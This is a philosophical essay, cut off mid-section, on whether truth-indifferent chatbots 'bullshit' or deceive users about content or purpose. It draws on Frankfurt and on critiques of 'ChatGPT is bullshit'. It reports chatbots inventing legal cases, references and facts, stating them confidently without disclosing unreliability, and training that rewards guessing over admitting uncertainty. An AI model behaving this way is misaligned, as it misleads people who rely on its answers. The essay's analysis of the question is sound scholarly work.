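# Whether an AI system that is indifferent to truth deceives: misleading about content and misleading about purpose

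## What liars and bullshitters misrepresent

A language model is a program that engineers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and a chatbot is a product built on one. Chatbots answer questions in fluent and usually confident prose. Since ChatGPT brought them to a mass public in late 2022, philosophers have disagreed about what kind of speech this is, or whether it is speech at all. One influential answer is that it is "bullshit", the term Harry Frankfurt used in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit* for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. If the term fits, we can ask whether a system that is indifferent to truth deceives its readers, and about what. It might mislead them about content, by causing a false belief about the subject of the statement, or about purpose, by causing a false belief about what the speaker is trying to do, for example that it is trying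 to report the facts.

A statement can mislead someone about its purpose even when its content is true. Suppose a woman writing a local history asks a chatbot when her town's railway station opened, and it replies that the station opened in 1874. The chatbot has not run a search or consulted any records; its model has produced a likely continuation of her question. She copies the year into her notes, believing that someone or something had checked it. The year happens to be right, so she now has a true belief about the station. If she was deceived at all, she was deceived about where the answer came from and what it was for. Whether that counts as deception depends on what deceiving is, which philosophers were debating long before chatbots existed.

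### Lying, deceiving and asserting

The traditional definition of lying has four conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). A person lies when she makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner who wants to mislead his interrogators tells them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he thinks the man is with his cousins. The comrade is in fact in the cemetery, so the prisoner's statement is true, but he has still lied.

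On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This can be done without making a statement, as in Kant's example of packing a bag, as if for a journey, to catch a thief. Deceiving requires success, but a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. Sartre's prisoner lied to his interrogators but did not deceive them about where his comrade was.

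Both definitions require an intention and a belief that what is conveyed is false. The belief requirement looks too strict for an indifferent speaker, and some philosophers have relaxed it. If Michael has no idea what condition a bridge is in, persuades Gertrude that it is safe, and it turns out to be dangerous, he seems to have deceived her, although he never thought it unsafe. Thomas Carson's amended definition covers this case because it requires only that the deceiver intentionally cause a false belief that he does not himself believe true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the objection behind this amendment is not necessarily compelling. Under another amendment, it is also deception to sustain a false belief that the person would otherwise have dropped. This matters for chatbots because a reader may already assume that chatbots look things up. A few philosophers also drop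 the intention requirement and allow that people can deceive by accident, but many others reserve the word "mislead" for that.

People can also deceive with the truth. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before, and her answer leaves John with a false belief about Valentino. A true statement that misleads someone about the facts is called a palter, and by the traditional definition it is not a lie. The railway answer is not a palter either, because the historian has no false belief about the station. If the answer misled her, it was about something else.

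That something else involves assertion, the act of claiming that something is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* surveys a long dispute about what assertion requires beyond uttering a declarative sentence. Max Black and Donald Davidson held that a speaker who asserts something represents herself as believing it; Peter Unger and Michael Slote made the stronger claim that she represents herself as knowing it. Their evidence is that "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining" sounds self-defeating, even though it could be true. On an account derived from Paul Grice, the speaker must intend the hearer to believe the content partly because he recognises that intention. Timothy Williamson instead defines assertion by the rule that one must assert only what one knows. On another view, which Marsili's *The definition of assertion* calls influential, the asserter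 commits herself to the truth of what she says. *Peirce on Assertion, Speech Acts, and Taking Responsibility* traces an early version to C. S. Peirce, who held that someone who asserts a proposition takes responsibility for its truth.

Two points from this dispute are enough to address the question about chatbots. An assertion presents its content as true, and it makes the speaker answerable for that content. A hearer who takes a sentence as an assertion therefore believes its content and also something about the person or system that produced it. She can be wrong about the person or system even when the content is true.

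### From the money in the pocket to the bullshitter's enterprise

Frankfurt begins with Max Black's definition of humbug as deceptive misrepresentation, short of lying, of somebody's own thoughts, feelings or attitudes. To see what "short of lying" could mean, he considers a man who lies about how much money is in his pocket. If the lie works, the victim has a false belief about the money and another about the liar's mind, since she thinks he believes what he told her. He never said that he believed it but only gave her good reason to infer it, so one can say that he misrepresented his own belief without, strictly, lying about it.

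The next example is a Fourth of July orator who speaks bombastically about a blessed country whose founders had divine guidance. He is not lying, because he is not trying to make his listeners believe things about American history that he thinks are false. He wants them to see him as a patriot with deep feelings about his nation's origins and mission, and he does not much care what they believe about the founders.

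Black's definition fits this speaker well, but Frankfurt thinks it mistakes what a bullshitter misrepresents. If the orator really is a patriot and has every feeling he displays, he gives no false impression of his feelings. The speech is still fake in some way, because he talks as if he were telling people about the past, when the past has no bearing on what he chooses to say.

Frankfurt bases his account of this indifference on a much smaller incident. Fania Pascal, who knew Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s, told him after having her tonsils out that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He was disgusted, and told her that she did not know what such a dog feels like. As Frankfurt reconstructs the complaint, Pascal described her state very specifically without submitting to the discipline that accurate description requires. Her fault was that "she is not even trying".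 She was not lying, since she did feel bad and could be sure that run-over dogs do too, and she had not made a careless mistake. From this Frankfurt draws his best-known claim, that the essence of bullshit is a lack of connection to a concern with truth, an "indifference to how things really are".

A speaker who takes no care over the truth may still take great care over style. Advertising and political speech contain bullshit that people have crafted carefully, testing each word and image on the public. Ben Kotzee points out that Frankfurt acknowledges a tension between bullshit as shoddy communication and bullshit as highly polished deception. Frankfurt responds that even polished bullshit has something substandard about it, since its maker is trying to get away with something.

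Frankfurt insists that bullshit need not be false. He places it nearer to bluffing than to lying and compares it to a counterfeit. A counterfeit banknote may be an exact copy of a real one, in which case the only fault is in how someone made it. In the same way, a bullshitter fakes things without necessarily getting them wrong. This comparison applies to the railway station example. The year 1874 is correct, and a reader who inspects the sentence will find nothing wrong with it, so any defect would be in how the sentence was produced.

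A liar must think he knows the truth, and he has to fit his falsehood among the true things that surround it. A bullshitter is less constrained because he can make up the surroundings too. Frankfurt concludes that bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lying is, because a liar still attends to the facts, while a person who habitually says whatever suits him may lose the habit of doing so. He also thinks, with public life in mind, that bullshit is unavoidable whenever people have to talk about things they do not know.

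The bull session, one of his cases, is not bullshit, although it seems at first to meet every condition given so far. In a bull session, people try out opinions on religion, politics or sex to hear how they sound and how others respond. The speakers are to some degree unconstrained by a concern with truth. But everyone understands that they are not committed to what they say, so they are not pretending to report their beliefs. The same words, spoken with the same lack of concern, would be bullshit if the audience took them for sincere testimony.

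A speaker can misrepresent the facts, his beliefs about the facts, or his purpose in speaking. Liars and bullshitters differ in which of these they misrepresent.

| Case | The facts | The speaker's beliefs about them | The speaker's enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the money | Yes | Yes | Yes: he hides that he is leading the hearer away from the truth |
| Mary's palter | Yes, by implication | Yes, by implication | Yes, in the same way |
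| The orator's speech | Not his aim | Not his aim | Yes: he hides that the truth does not matter to what he says |
| Honest mistake | Yes, unintentionally | No | No |
| Bull session | No | No | No |

Liars and bullshitters both present themselves as trying to communicate the truth, and both depend on the audience believing this, but they conceal different facts about themselves. The liar conceals that he wants his hearer to believe something he supposes false, while the bullshitter, in Frankfurt's account, conceals that the truth-values of his statements "are of no central interest to him". The bullshitter must deceive people about what he is trying to do, and he may also mislead them about the facts or about what he believes.

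### Two tests in one essay

That last claim is hard to reconcile with the earlier one. When Frankfurt discusses Pascal, he says the essence of bullshit is a lack of concern with truth. When he compares the bullshitter with the liar, he says its "only indispensably distinctive characteristic" is an attempt to deceive people about what one is doing. He does not explain how the two fit together, and his own examples seem to meet the first condition without the second. Pascal had a sore throat and was reaching for a colourful comparison, and she had no enterprise to hide. People in a bull session also lack concern with truth without deceiving anyone, and Frankfurt says the bull session is not bullshit. This implies that indifference to truth is not enough for bullshit, so it is odd to call it the essence. Frankfurt could reply that he was only explaining how Pascal's remark struck Wittgenstein,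 who took it as a serious report of how she felt. That reply would make his account consistent, but he would have to give up Pascal's remark as an example of bullshit, and he had used it to introduce the first condition.

Readers of Frankfurt's essay have treated its two conditions, indifference to truth and deception, in different ways. Briciu (2021), in *Bullshit, trust, and evidence*, reads Frankfurt as saying that the bullshitter is indifferent to the truth of what he communicates and intends to hide this. Both conditions are then about the speaker's mind, since indifference is an attitude and hiding it takes an intention to deceive. Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, doubts that a single account can fit everything in the essay. He drops the carelessness about truth, which he knows is the essay's celebrated central idea, and keeps the deception. His model of bullshit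 is a television advertisement that gives viewers the impression, without saying so, that scientists have vetted an untested weight-loss pill. Some of the people who made it may know exactly what is true. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, who applied the concept to ChatGPT, keep both conditions and use them to distinguish "soft" bullshit, which involves no intention to mislead about the speaker's agenda, from "hard" bullshit, which does.

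With a human speaker, the choice between the tests often makes little practical difference, because a person who does not care whether he is right usually tries to hide it. The choice matters far more with a machine. The positive test requires an attempt to deceive, and someone who applies it to a chatbot has to find that attempt somewhere. The negative test looks easier to pass, though how easy depends on what "indifference" means. It can be an attitude, like that of the orator who could have cared about history but does not, or a mere absence of concern. A pair of dice also has no concern for truth, but nobody would call a throw of the dice bullshit for that reason.

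There is a third way to understand it, as a missing dependence: what the speaker says does not depend on whether it is true. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, explore a test of this sort for human speakers. A speaker fails to be guided by the truth, they propose, if two things hold:

- if she believed the statement true, she would make it for certain reasons;
- if she believed it false, she would still make it, for the same reasons.

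Their example is Louise, who wants to sell Tom an umbrella and tells him that it is always raining in Chicago at that time of year, though she believes the opposite. She would have said the same thing for the same purpose if she had believed it, so on this test she is bullshitting as well as lying. Jerry, who invents a dinner with his mother to get out of an invitation, is only lying. If the dinner had been real, he would have mentioned it for that reason. Stokke and Fallis are tentative about the contrast and raise the obvious objection themselves, that one could say Louise, too, would have spoken because it was true.

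As they state it, the test needs a speaker with beliefs and reasons, but we can apply it to a machine by replacing beliefs with facts. Would the chatbot still have answered 1874 if the station had opened in 1881? If the guidebooks and newspapers in its training text would then have contained the date 1881, perhaps its answer would have changed too. Its output would then be truth-tracking, meaning that it varies with the facts for whatever reason, even if the chatbot had no concern for truth in the orator's sense or in Pascal's. So a chatbot may lack concern for truth while its output still depends on the facts, and showing that either the concern or the dependence is missing does not automatically show that the other is.

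Critics have also produced counterexamples to each of the conditions. Andreas Stokke's example, as Briciu retells it, is Lisa, who is planning a fishing trip with friends to a lake she knows nothing about. When one of them says she hopes the fishing is good there, Lisa, caught up in the excitement, exclaims that it is outstanding. She cares whether this is true, yet many people would say that she is bullshitting. Thomas Carson counts some evasive answers as bullshit, and an evasive speaker may be extremely careful about truth, like an exam candidate who cannot answer the question and fills the page with correct remarks about a neighbouring topic. G. A. Cohen's *Deeper into Bullshit* challenges both conditions with the case of an honest reader who believes some bullshit and repeats it in good faith. Cohen says that she utters bullshit with no disregard for truth and no wish to mislead anyone.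 For him, her words are bullshit because of a fault in the words themselves, and the fault that interests him most is an obscurity that nobody can clear up. By the same reasoning, a speaker who does not care about the truth but happens to say something clear and correct, such as the sentence about the railway station, has not produced bullshit in Cohen's sense.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. Cohen says that he and Frankfurt are interested in different things with the same name, so his case of the honest reader limits the scope of Frankfurt's account without refuting it. Easwaran, who defends Frankfurt's concept as useful, adds that audiences often call something bullshit because they reasonably, if mistakenly, believe that a bullshitter must have produced it. Lisa's case is harder to dismiss, because she is just the kind of casual talker Frankfurt set out to describe.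 Briciu takes her as a reason to replace indifference to truth with carelessness about evidence, and he concludes that bullshit is a form of misleading speech rather than a form of deception. Zubia Landa (2025), in *On bullshit and lies*, reports that philosophers have yet to agree on a definition of bullshit, or on what indifference to the truth amounts to. Anyone who claims that chatbots do or do not bullshit is therefore also taking a position on what the word means.

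### How a language model produces an answer

How a statement was produced matters here, and the "1874" on the historian's screen came from a model trained roughly as follows. Engineers gather a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually followed, its penalty is −log *p*, which is small when *p* is close to 1 and grows quickly as *p* approaches 0. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's billions or more of internal numbers to lower the penalty a little, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. The formula has no term for truth. The model still learns many truths, because much of what people write is true, and a program cannot become good at completing sentences about railway stations without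 picking up a good deal about them. It learns popular errors in the same way.

The resulting model continues text, and further training makes it answer questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and engineers adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. This rewards whatever the raters prefer, which includes accuracy when they can recognise it and may also include an assured tone. More recently, developers have added training on problems with checkable results, where the model receives a reward if its solution to a mathematical problem matches the known answer or its program passes a set of tests. This training rewards correctness itself, but only on questions that come with such a check, which a question about the opening date of a small station usually does not.

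A trained model answers by computing probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, often with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Many current chatbots generate a long stretch of working before they reply. They can also run a search or a calculation, and the results are added to the text the model continues. The historian's chatbot used none of these extra steps. If it had searched first, it might have based its reply on a page from the railway's own archive, and the sentence she copied into her notes could still have been identical.

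## The case that chatbots mislead about what they are doing

*ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by the Glasgow philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, implies that the chatbot that gave the historian her date was bullshitting, even though the date was right. Wyatt, in *Output first*, credits the paper with starting the recent philosophical debate. The three philosophers are sure that ChatGPT produces text without concern for whether it is true, but less sure that it also tries to deceive its readers about what it is doing, because that depends on disputed views about minds. Only the second claim would make the chatbot a deceiver.

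### Why they reject "lie" and "hallucination"

The paper is partly an objection to the word "hallucination", which engineers and journalists usually use when a chatbot produces a falsehood. In one of its examples, a lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare a brief and discovered that most of the cases in it did not exist. In another, researchers asked ChatGPT for evidence to support what it had written about a biological topic, and it supplied five references dated to the early 2000s. None of the papers existed, and the database numbers beside them belonged to unrelated papers.

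Hicks, Humphries and Slater do not think this is lying. A liar must believe her statement is false, and they see strong reasons to doubt that ChatGPT has beliefs it is trying to share. Nothing in their account of how it works suggests that it looks up the real cases and then avoids them.

*AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a July 2024 Scientific American article for general readers, gives the clearest version of the objection to "hallucination". When Macbeth sees a dagger that isn't there, his eyesight, which normally shows him what is there, has gone wrong. ChatGPT has no eyesight, and it invents a legal case by the same process it uses to name a real one, so "hallucination" wrongly suggests a malfunction. The article rejects "confabulation", an alternative suggested by a journalist, for a similar reason. A person confabulates when she fills a gap in her memory,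 which implies that she is remembering the rest of the time.

They think calling a chatbot's errors "hallucinations" has practical effects. The word suggests that the system is misperceiving the world, and the obvious remedy for that is better inputs, such as a database or a search engine. In their account, attempts to do this had disappointed. ChatGPT improved only moderately at simple mathematics when developers connected it to the calculation program Wolfram Alpha, partly because it wrote its queries the way it wrote everything else, by estimating what a query would look like. They also worry that the word encourages people to see a human mind in the software and to blame the software for mistakes that its makers or users should answer for.

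If a chatbot's true and false sentences come from the same process, "hallucination" may well be a bad name for the false ones, but we still don't know whether that process is sensitive to the truth. A barometer, for example, produces its right and wrong readings by one mechanism and is still an instrument for measuring pressure.

### Soft bullshit and the rock

Hicks, Humphries and Slater turn Frankfurt's two tests for bullshit into a general kind with two varieties:

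- **Bullshit** in general is any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
- **Hard bullshit** is bullshit that a speaker produces with the intention of misleading the audience about the speaker's agenda.
- **Soft bullshit** is bullshit that a speaker produces without that intention.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" gives several reasons for recognizing soft bullshit. One is Frankfurt's example of Pascal, who was hiding nothing from Wittgenstein. Another is advertising, such as the Marlboro advertisements Frankfurt discusses, which associate smokers with the bravery of cowboys. It is hard to believe that the advertisers were pretending to hold this view of smokers, since everybody expects advertisements to mislead. Frankfurt also warns that indifference to truth is dangerous, and the danger he describes seems to exist whether or not the speaker hides the indifference.

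The argument that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit goes by cases:

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it does not.
2. If it has none, then trivially it does not intend to convey truths.
3. If it has some, they aim at convincing, humanlike text, because that is what its engineers built it to produce.
4. So in either case it does not intend to convey truths, and it is indifferent to whether its output is true.
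5. So it is a soft bullshitter, if not a hard one.

They anticipate the reply that true sentences are often likely, so a system that predicts likely text will say many true things. They accept this but say it makes no difference, because a practised human bullshitter also mixes in a good deal of truth to help convince people.

Step 4 cannot infer indifference to truth just from the lack of an intention to convey truths, because a liar also lacks that intention and is far from indifferent. The argument also needs the premise that ChatGPT does not intend to conceal the truth, which the argument's defenders would happily add. Even then, a novelist writing a story intends neither to report the facts nor to hide them, and that does not make the novel bullshit.

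Hicks, Humphries and Slater themselves raise the most serious objection, that a rock is also unable to care about truth. A rock cannot care about anything, yet it would be absurd to call it a bullshitter. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text. A book can contain bullshit without being a bullshitter, but ChatGPT produces new sentences that look like speech acts and that neither its designers nor its users compose. They say most philosophers agree that these sentences are usually meaningful. They add that ChatGPT's design, unlike that of a pen or dictionary, makes attempts at bullshit succeed.

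Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meanings, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Hicks, Humphries and Slater say in a footnote that even if the output is strictly meaningless, we can still talk about it as if it expressed propositions. This is enough to explain why the historian finds a date in the sentence. But it is an awkward way to defend the charge of bullshit, because if we are only pretending that the machine has said something, it is unclear why we are not also only pretending that it bullshits.

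Even if we grant that the sentences are meaningful, the answer to the rock objection still applies to too many things. A talking clock produces the sentence "It is ten past four" when someone presses a button. The sentence is meaningful, it looks like an assertion, and nobody composed it for the occasion. The clock has no intentions, so it does not intend to convey truths. Step 2 therefore moves it toward counting as a soft bullshitter, even if it always gives the correct time.

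The natural reply is that the clock's makers built it to give the right time, whereas OpenAI built ChatGPT to sound convincing. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. The clock and the chatbot both lack intentions, so that lack cannot be what makes one of them a bullshitter. They differ in what engineers built them to do. Step 2 therefore needs the same claim about engineering that supports step 3, so the argument by cases has only one support, though it seemed to have two. A claim about engineering can also be true of one chatbot but false of its successor.

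The rock example poses another problem for the charge, since a language model may also be unable to care about the truth. Wyatt relays an objection from two critics, Gunkel and Coghlan, that a human soft bullshitter does not care about the truth of what he says but is capable of caring, while it is highly contentious whether a language model is. The Fourth of July orator differs from a pair of dice in the same way. Humphries, in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, a recorded explanation of the paper, says that language models are soft bullshitters precisely because they cannot, by definition, care about the truth, which makes them more like the rock. If the charge is to have any force, it has to rest on what the system does with language and not only on its lack of concern for truth, and "indifference" has to mean that its output does not depend on the truth.

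Even if chatbots produce soft bullshit, that alone does not amount to deception. Soft bullshit by definition involves no intention to mislead anyone about the speaker's agenda, and the traditional definition of deception requires an intention to mislead. The historian may still have formed a false belief about where her date came from, but soft bullshit does not require that she did, because its definition places no conditions on the audience.

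### The argument from function

Humphries explains that hard bullshit involves deception about what the speaker is up to. The deception cannot be about the content, he says, because the bullshitter does not care whether the content is true. He does not believe that language models are close to general intelligence. If they were, and really had intentions, he thinks this would be worse for them, because they would then intend to deceive us.

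In their 2024 paper, Hicks, Humphries and Slater try to show that ChatGPT might qualify without a mind like ours. (They also argue that makers and users can supply an intention to deceive if the program has none.) They start from the claim that ChatGPT's primary function is to imitate human speech. Engineers produced the system by a process much like artificial selection, in which training strengthens whatever brings the output closer to the result they reward. Philosophers who want to explain minds in terms of natural processes have long thought that selection can give a thing a direction or goal. On this view, the heart is for pumping blood because hearts persisted through evolution by pumping it, and the aims of animals and people have a similar explanation. So if ChatGPT has anything like an intention, it is to do what its training selected for. Hicks, Humphries and Slater take that to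 be presenting itself as a conversational partner, and they conclude that ChatGPT tries to make the reader believe that a being with beliefs and intentions wrote the text.

This argument has an advantage over the argument by cases, because it gives a reason to attribute one aim to the system rather than another. But that reason depends on an accurate account of what training selected for. Imitation is a fair description of the first stage of training, but it fits reinforcement learning from human feedback less well. The raters know they are comparing a machine's outputs, and developers generally ask them which answer is better, not which one seems more human. Training on problems with checkable results selects for correct answers. If selection confers goals, a model trained this way has acquired the goal of getting those problems right, in the same thin sense in which ChatGPT was supposed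 to have the goal of posing as a person. Someone who accepts the argument from function therefore has to look at how engineers trained a particular chatbot before saying what it is trying to do.

The paper supports the argument with an idea from Daniel Dennett. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards something means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A person playing chess against a computer does this when she thinks that it wants to protect its queen. The stance is useful when we do not know the details of how a thing works, as with ChatGPT, whose procedure for forming replies nobody wrote by hand. Hicks, Humphries and Slater think we would predict its behaviour badly if we supposed that it wanted to tell the truth, and no better if we supposed that it hallucinated, since we would then try to correct its beliefs or improve its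 inputs. They say we do better to treat it as a hard bullshitter, because we can then tell where it will go wrong.

We can check this against the lawyer's case. Someone who assumed that ChatGPT wanted to produce a convincing brief would have expected correctly formatted case names, whether or not the cases existed. That prediction is good and supports the claim that the ChatGPT of 2023 behaved as if it were indifferent to truth. But a soft bullshitter would have produced the same brief. Showing that hard bullshit is the better description would require behaviour that makes sense only if the system is trying to hide something about itself.

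The aim that the paper proposes, passing as a person, explains chatbots' behaviour poorly. A system with that aim would avoid mentioning that it was a computer program, and it would not write a thousand words in a few seconds. Today's main chatbots ordinarily say that they are AIs when users ask whether they are human. The aim of pleasing the user would predict their behaviour better, and pursuing that aim may or may not involve deception.

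### Hiding indifference and posing as a speaker

"Misleading about one's agenda" can mean misleading people about which aims a speaker has or about whether there is a speaker with aims at all. Frankfurt's orator does the first. He hides his indifference to the truth about the founders, but the crowd is right to think that a man with plans and opinions is addressing them. Hicks, Humphries and Slater describe a chatbot that does the second, because it is "trying to seem like something that has an agenda" when often it has none.

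A reader can make either mistake without the other. The historian may know that her chatbot is software with no plans or opinions and still believe that it gives a date only when the date has some backing. People have similar beliefs about calculators and printed timetables. A man who talks every night to a companion chatbot may feel sure that it has wishes of its own but never trust it to get a date right. Scientific American's article mentions a Google employee who came to believe that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, an extreme case of what computer scientists call the ELIZA effect, after a 1960s chatbot that drew similar reactions. That belief did not commit him to any view of how well the chatbot checked its facts.

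Evidence for one deception is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other. Small talk, sympathy and the word "I" are evidence about whether a chatbot poses as somebody. The invented cases help show whether it cares about truth, and their flawless formatting helps show whether a reader could tell. *ChatGPT is bullshit* attributes to ChatGPT an intention to pose, but most of its examples are of invented or mistaken facts. The two deceptions may be linked, since someone who takes a chatbot for a sincere speaker will probably assume that it cares about being right. But that needs evidence from readers, who might even trust an impersonal answer in the style of an encyclopedia more than a friendly one.

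The claim about posing also has an internal difficulty. If ChatGPT does intend to make us believe that it has intentions, then it has at least one, and our belief is true. If it has no intentions, our belief is false, but ChatGPT did not intend us to hold it, so by the paper's own definition this is not hard bullshit. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could answer that readers credit the chatbot with much more than a bare, function-based aim, and mistakenly imagine something that has opinions about railways and wants to be helpful. This answer probably works, but it makes the deception a matter of degree. Readers are wrong about how rich the system's mental life is, and philosophers disagree about how rich it is.

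Concealing indifference to truth does not raise this problem. A system could have a thin, functional goal, such as producing answers that people rate highly, and its readers could wrongly think that it aims to produce true answers.

### Actors and imitators

Imitation is not enough for deception. An actor playing a doctor imitates one as closely as he can, but nobody in the theatre believes he is medically qualified. The audience knows what he is doing, as people do in a bull session. Likewise, if users of a chatbot know that they are exchanging text with a program, its fluent first-person English does not deceive them about its nature. The 2024 paper argues that ChatGPT attempts to deceive because its function is to imitate human speech. That argument needs a further premise, that the imitation is meant to pass for the real thing.

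Its authors come close to admitting the alternative when they remark in Scientific American that even the idea of ChatGPT having a conversation with us "might be a bit of a pretense". A pretence that both sides understand is not a deception, and here the user is the one who has to understand it.

But the comparison with actors only partly defends chatbots. A woman who hears an actor mention the opening date of a railway station does not copy it into her notes, since she knows that the playwright could have chosen any year, whereas the historian did copy the chatbot's answer. Companies offer chatbots as a way of finding things out, and a user who knows that a chatbot is only imitating a person may still take its sentences as reports. She is like a patient who knows that the man in the white coat is an actor but has heard that he gives sound medical advice. Telling her that he is an actor does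 not correct her false belief that his advice is sound.

A chatbot that identifies itself as AI is more plausibly accused of concealing its indifference to truth than of posing as something it is not. The paper's argument for hard bullshit does little to support the first charge, because it is about posing.

### Deceiving by saying nothing

Gorrieri (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Full of Bullshit?*, defends the charge of concealment without asking whether ChatGPT intends anything. She replaces Frankfurt's account with three requirements: a bullshitter has no regard for whether her statement is true, she does not disclose this indifference, and the statement serves an ulterior motive. This account requires a failure to disclose instead of an attempt to deceive, and a program can fail to disclose something whether or not it has a mind.

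To show that ChatGPT disregards the truth, Gorrieri asked it to name the biggest mushroom that ever existed. It described an *Amanita muscaria* found in Australia, 1.75 metres across and weighing 25 kilograms. She found no record of it. When she asked the same question again, ChatGPT named an 11-kilogram specimen of a different species, *Fistulina hepatica*. She regards this as proof that its makers trained it to produce plausible text and not to evaluate whether its statements are true.

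The example is striking, but it does not prove indifference to truth. The two answers show that the output was unreliable on this question and that nothing in it indicated this. A quiz contestant who has no idea may also guess differently on two occasions, even though she badly wants to be right. The test also covers only one obscure question, on which a model has little information to draw. The same chatbot would presumably have named the capital of France correctly every time. Gorrieri also relies on describing the model as choosing each word because it is the most likely one "and nothing else", which leaves out the reinforcement learning from human feedback that ChatGPT had already received.

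Gorrieri's case for non-disclosure is better. If a text is openly nonsense, readers know not to look for truth in it. Otherwise they assume that a statement has something to do with the facts, and ChatGPT presented its giant mushroom as confidently as it would a well-known fact. Gorrieri points out that it could add warnings. When she asked about psychedelic mushrooms, it declined to give information on their use and urged care and respect for local laws. It could have warned her about its own reliability in the same way.

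By October 2024, ChatGPT's page carried a notice that it could make mistakes and that users should check important information. Gorrieri calls this the closest thing to an admission of indifference, and suspects that its purpose was to protect OpenAI from liability. But admitting fallibility is different from admitting indifference to truth. The editors of a careful encyclopedia might print the same warning. A user who takes the notice seriously will trust the chatbot somewhat less, but she can still believe that it is trying to get things right. If the chatbot is indifferent to truth, she remains mistaken about its purpose.

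The third requirement is an ulterior motive, which Gorrieri finds in OpenAI's interest in keeping people in the chat. She argues that whoever produces the words need not have the motive, since a copywriter produces bullshit on behalf of a client. She quotes stock phrases such as "Enjoy your flavorful Roasted Salmon!" as signs of the motive, because they sound to her like advertising slogans. This evidence is thin, since cookery books also use cheerful phrases, and a company that wants people to keep using its product has at least some reason to make the answers accurate.

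Another drawback of Gorrieri's account is that it requires only silence, so it counts as bullshit some speech in which nobody has tried to deceive anyone. That may be a reasonable use of the word, but a critic who claims that chatbots deceive, rather than merely leave something out, still has to explain why the silence amounts to deception. Perhaps it does because people rightly expect a speaker to warn them if she is not trying to be accurate. Gorrieri also compares chatbots with fictional characters, citing work on social robots as machines with a "fictional overlay". If users treated everything a chatbot produced as fiction, they would not expect its statements to be true, and its failure to disclose would mislead nobody. Her argument works only if users treat the character as fictional but the mushroom as real, which is entirely possible.

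### A picture from 2023, and what its authors have said since

The argument so far depends on whether chatbots are in fact indifferent to truth, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater describe the chatbots of 2023. Their paper discusses GPT-4 and Google's Bard, and the studies it cites on connecting chatbots to search engines and calculators are from that year. They knew that OpenAI planned to train models to reason step by step, but doubted that this would completely solve the problem of accuracy. They added that the result might be better described as a broader form of AI than as a language model.

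Developers have since made such training routine, and many chatbots now search for sources before they answer. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on how to study AI errors, notes that in August 2025 OpenAI credited GPT-5 with "significant advances" in reducing hallucinations. Chatbots still give false answers, however. In a passage that Wyatt quotes from *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI researchers blame standard training and evaluation for rewarding guesses over admissions of uncertainty. Their explanation is close to the critics' view, although they keep the word "hallucinate". It makes a chatbot resemble a student who guesses because a blank answer scores nothing, and such a student is much closer to Frankfurt's bullshitter than to Macbeth. But she may also care a good deal about guessing right, and the rewards she responds to do depend on the truth.

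Hicks, Humphries and Slater have not withdrawn their view. Slater and Humphries (2025) returned to the dispute over vocabulary in *Another reason to call bullshit on AI "hallucinations"*, and the University of Glasgow staff page *Dr Michael Hicks* lists a 2026 reply by all three to a critic named Licon, titled *LLMs bullshit by design*. In *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up*, Slater (2025) again defines the charge as indifference to the truth. He acknowledges that reducing the share of false output is a high priority for developers, but holds that chatbots can do harm without inventing anything. His post shows an AI-generated summary responding to a question about how many rocks to eat. A system that answered by faithfully repeating a joke from a satirical website would give dangerous advice without making anything up.

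Better accuracy does not refute this form of the charge, which is about how the text is produced, because a bullshitter can usually be right. But "by design" is a claim about particular designs, and developers have changed them. If engineers reward a model for correct answers and have it consult sources before it replies, a defender of the 2024 paper has to show that the output still does not depend on the truth, or accept the paper's own suggestion that such a system is no longer just a language model. Accepting this would preserve the thesis about language models, but the thesis would no longer apply to many of the chatbots that people now use.

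## The case that a chatbot is not a speaker and so cannot deceive

Hicks, Humphries and Slater call ChatGPT a bullshitter, and a bullshitter has to say something. Some philosophers deny that a chatbot ever does. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To bullshit, or to deceive someone in words, one must say something.
2. To say something, one must have a communicative intention.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.
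4. So chatbots say nothing, and they can neither bullshit nor deceive anyone in words.

If this is right, there is no point in asking whether a chatbot's bullshit is soft or hard, because both kinds need a speaker.

### What a communicative intention is

The idea of a communicative intention comes from Paul Grice's work on meaning in the 1950s. Suppose a guard on a station platform catches a passenger's eye and taps his watch. He wants her to believe that the train is about to leave. He also wants her to recognize this aim, and to believe him partly because she recognizes it. Together, these aims make up his communicative intention. If he had only glanced at his watch and hurried along the platform, she might have drawn the same conclusion, but he would not have told her anything.

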